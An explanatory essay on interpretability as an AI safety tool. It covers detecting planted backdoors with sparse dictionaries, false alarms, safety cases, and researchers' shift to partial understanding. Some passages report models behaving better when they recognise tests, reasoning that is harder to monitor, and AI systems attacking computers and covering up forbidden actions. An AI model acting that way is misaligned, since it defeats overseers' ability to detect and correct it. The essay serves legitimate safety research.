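Anthropic suggests dealing with missing features by working out how large a dictionary needs to be. Researchers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, and how many repetitions a dictionary needs to learn a feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor takes 500 examples and a dictionary needs 100 repetitions. A random fifth of the model's training data would then contain about 100 of the backdoor examples, roughly as many as the dictionary needs. A deliberate backdoor probably takes fewer examples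 than a problem that arises by accident, so a dictionary that can catch backdoors should catch accidental problems too.

The plan fails if the dictionary needs 1,000 repetitions, because even the full training data has only 500. The dictionary might also need to be very large. In 10 trillion tokens of training data, 500 examples are one per 20 billion tokens. If the backdoor's feature fired once per example, the dictionary would need 20 billion live features by the Claude 3 Sonnet rule of thumb, nearly 1,700 times as many as that model's largest dictionary had. If the feature fired on 100 tokens per example, the dictionary would need 200 million. Anthropic concedes that the experiment might show that the method needs an unreasonable number of features or samples.

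False alarms could be just as serious. A feature for intending harm may fire when the model writes dialogue for a villain such as Voldemort. Even if a high-concern feature fired wrongly in only one session in 10 million, a developer with 100 million sessions a day would get ten false alarms daily. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce that number but let more real problems through.

Anthropic judged that none of its three sketches fully dealt with sabotage. Its first misalignment safety case for a real model was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. An argument about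 nine pathways can support claims about known problems, but its strength depends on whether those nine represent the other pathways.

### The goal for 2027 and Nanda's reply

Dario Amodei set a more ambitious target in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to a brain scan that developers could use to check a model for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power.

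Detecting most problems is much weaker than showing that none exists. Suppose a model has five serious problems and the scan has an independent 80% chance of detecting each one. It would find four on average, which meets the goal of detecting most problems, but it would have a 67% chance of missing at least one. There is also no agreed total against which to measure "most", since nobody has a list of all the problems a model might have. Researchers could test the scan on planted problems, as Anthropic's sketch proposes.

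Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is partly a reply to Amodei's essay. Nanda used to accept the argument that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear but faking its internal activity should be much harder. Nanda now thinks people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has serious problems of its own, including superposition and errors in its best tools.

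Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and doubts that either approach will reach this for superintelligence without a breakthrough. Nanda therefore recommends combining many imperfect safeguards, including reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps for it and asking several copies of it the same question. Interpretability is useful in this combination if it catches problems that the other safeguards miss.

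In an example with invented numbers, two behavioural safeguards each miss 30% of dangerous models, and an interpretability check misses 60%. If their errors are independent, the two behavioural safeguards together miss 9%, and adding the interpretability check lowers this to 5.4%. That improvement is worth having, but to lower the figure from 9% to 0.1%, the interpretability check could miss only about 1%. If it missed the same models as the behavioural safeguards, it would add nothing.

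According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda isn't very confident about this, because it involves forecasting research that AI systems may soon do much faster than people.

### DeepMind and Anthropic change course

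On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers planted in a model.

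One reason for the change was that dictionaries still had large errors, which showed no sign of going away. Larger dictionaries had features for concepts that had previously been part of the error, so the error was not just interference between known features. Many models also compensate when researchers switch off one of their parts, which makes experiments hard to interpret. And models had begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there was more to explain.

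The team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, also didn't know how much lowering the error would help. Looking back, the researchers ask "What error do we need" and how to tell from an error score what the dictionaries can do. A perfect score would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew which imperfect score would be good enough for any particular purpose. The researchers now think they would have learned faster by testing the dictionaries on tasks.

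The DeepMind researchers argue that partial understanding has already proved useful. Their main example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but in about 8% after researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests from its activations. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, without a sparse autoencoder. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that such a direction could also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might itself cause the misbehaviour, but they doubt that this happened here.

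Some researchers suspect that networks have a readable structure that accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the tail or limit its effects. This makes sense for explaining why a model did something, since people usually want to know the main factors. It is riskier for ruling out a rare problem, which could lie in the tail.

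In the comments on the announcement post, one reader argued that researchers who ask for a practical benefit within ten years will miss fundamental discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used. The reader also complained that everyone seemed to have given up. Nanda and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, they have given up on complete reverse engineering. They still want some researchers to pursue it as one bet among several, and would judge the results by what they make possible.

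Anthropic's team announced its own move away from full understanding a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the company now needs interpretability for immediate safety work, and that reading what models write is becoming less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

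Investigators are also in demand because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain why, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, which its transcript may not show. The team also wants to predict how training will change a model's behaviour.

Most of this work can succeed with partial coverage. An investigator with a bad transcript already knows there is a problem and needs only the features that explain it. Monitoring for unwritten intentions is more demanding, because the absence of an alert is useful only if the monitor has good recall. Supporting a claim that no serious problem exists would take nearly complete knowledge, and neither team now makes gathering it a main goal.

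Other researchers still want to understand whole networks. Cammarata, whose essay on neurons appeared between the two announcements, thinks the outlook may be far better than the field had feared.

### Thresholds in company policies and laws

No known company policy or law requires developers to understand a minimum share of a model. Anthropic's original 2023 scaling policy came closest to making interpretability a condition. It suggested that the company might need interpretability to show that a highly capable model was unlikely to behave catastrophically, but it gave no figure and described this as an unsolved research problem.

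The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets capability thresholds for models and describes the precautions that should accompany them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the policy's design relies on flexibility and a "strong argument". Because Anthropic can change its contents at any time, thezvi concludes that the central principle is trust. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. Interpretability evidence can form part of the argument, but the company decides how much weight to give it.

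The best-known numerical thresholds in AI law are based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds determine which models the rules apply to, and a developer can comply without measuring coverage.

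Amodei's proposals for a US law take a similar approach. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists five principles: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the pace of development. Developers would have to assess the risks to alignment and monitoring before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block a model with unacceptable risks. An evaluator might well ask for interpretability evidence under such a law, but the principles do not specify how much would be enough.

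A coverage percentage would be a poor legal standard because developers could choose the most flattering measure. If a law required 90% coverage, the 2024 dictionary for GPT-4 could pass because it recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet when GPT-4 ran on the dictionary's features, it performed no better than a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A required detection rate for planted problems would be harder to inflate, as long as outsiders planted the problems and the developer did not know what they were.
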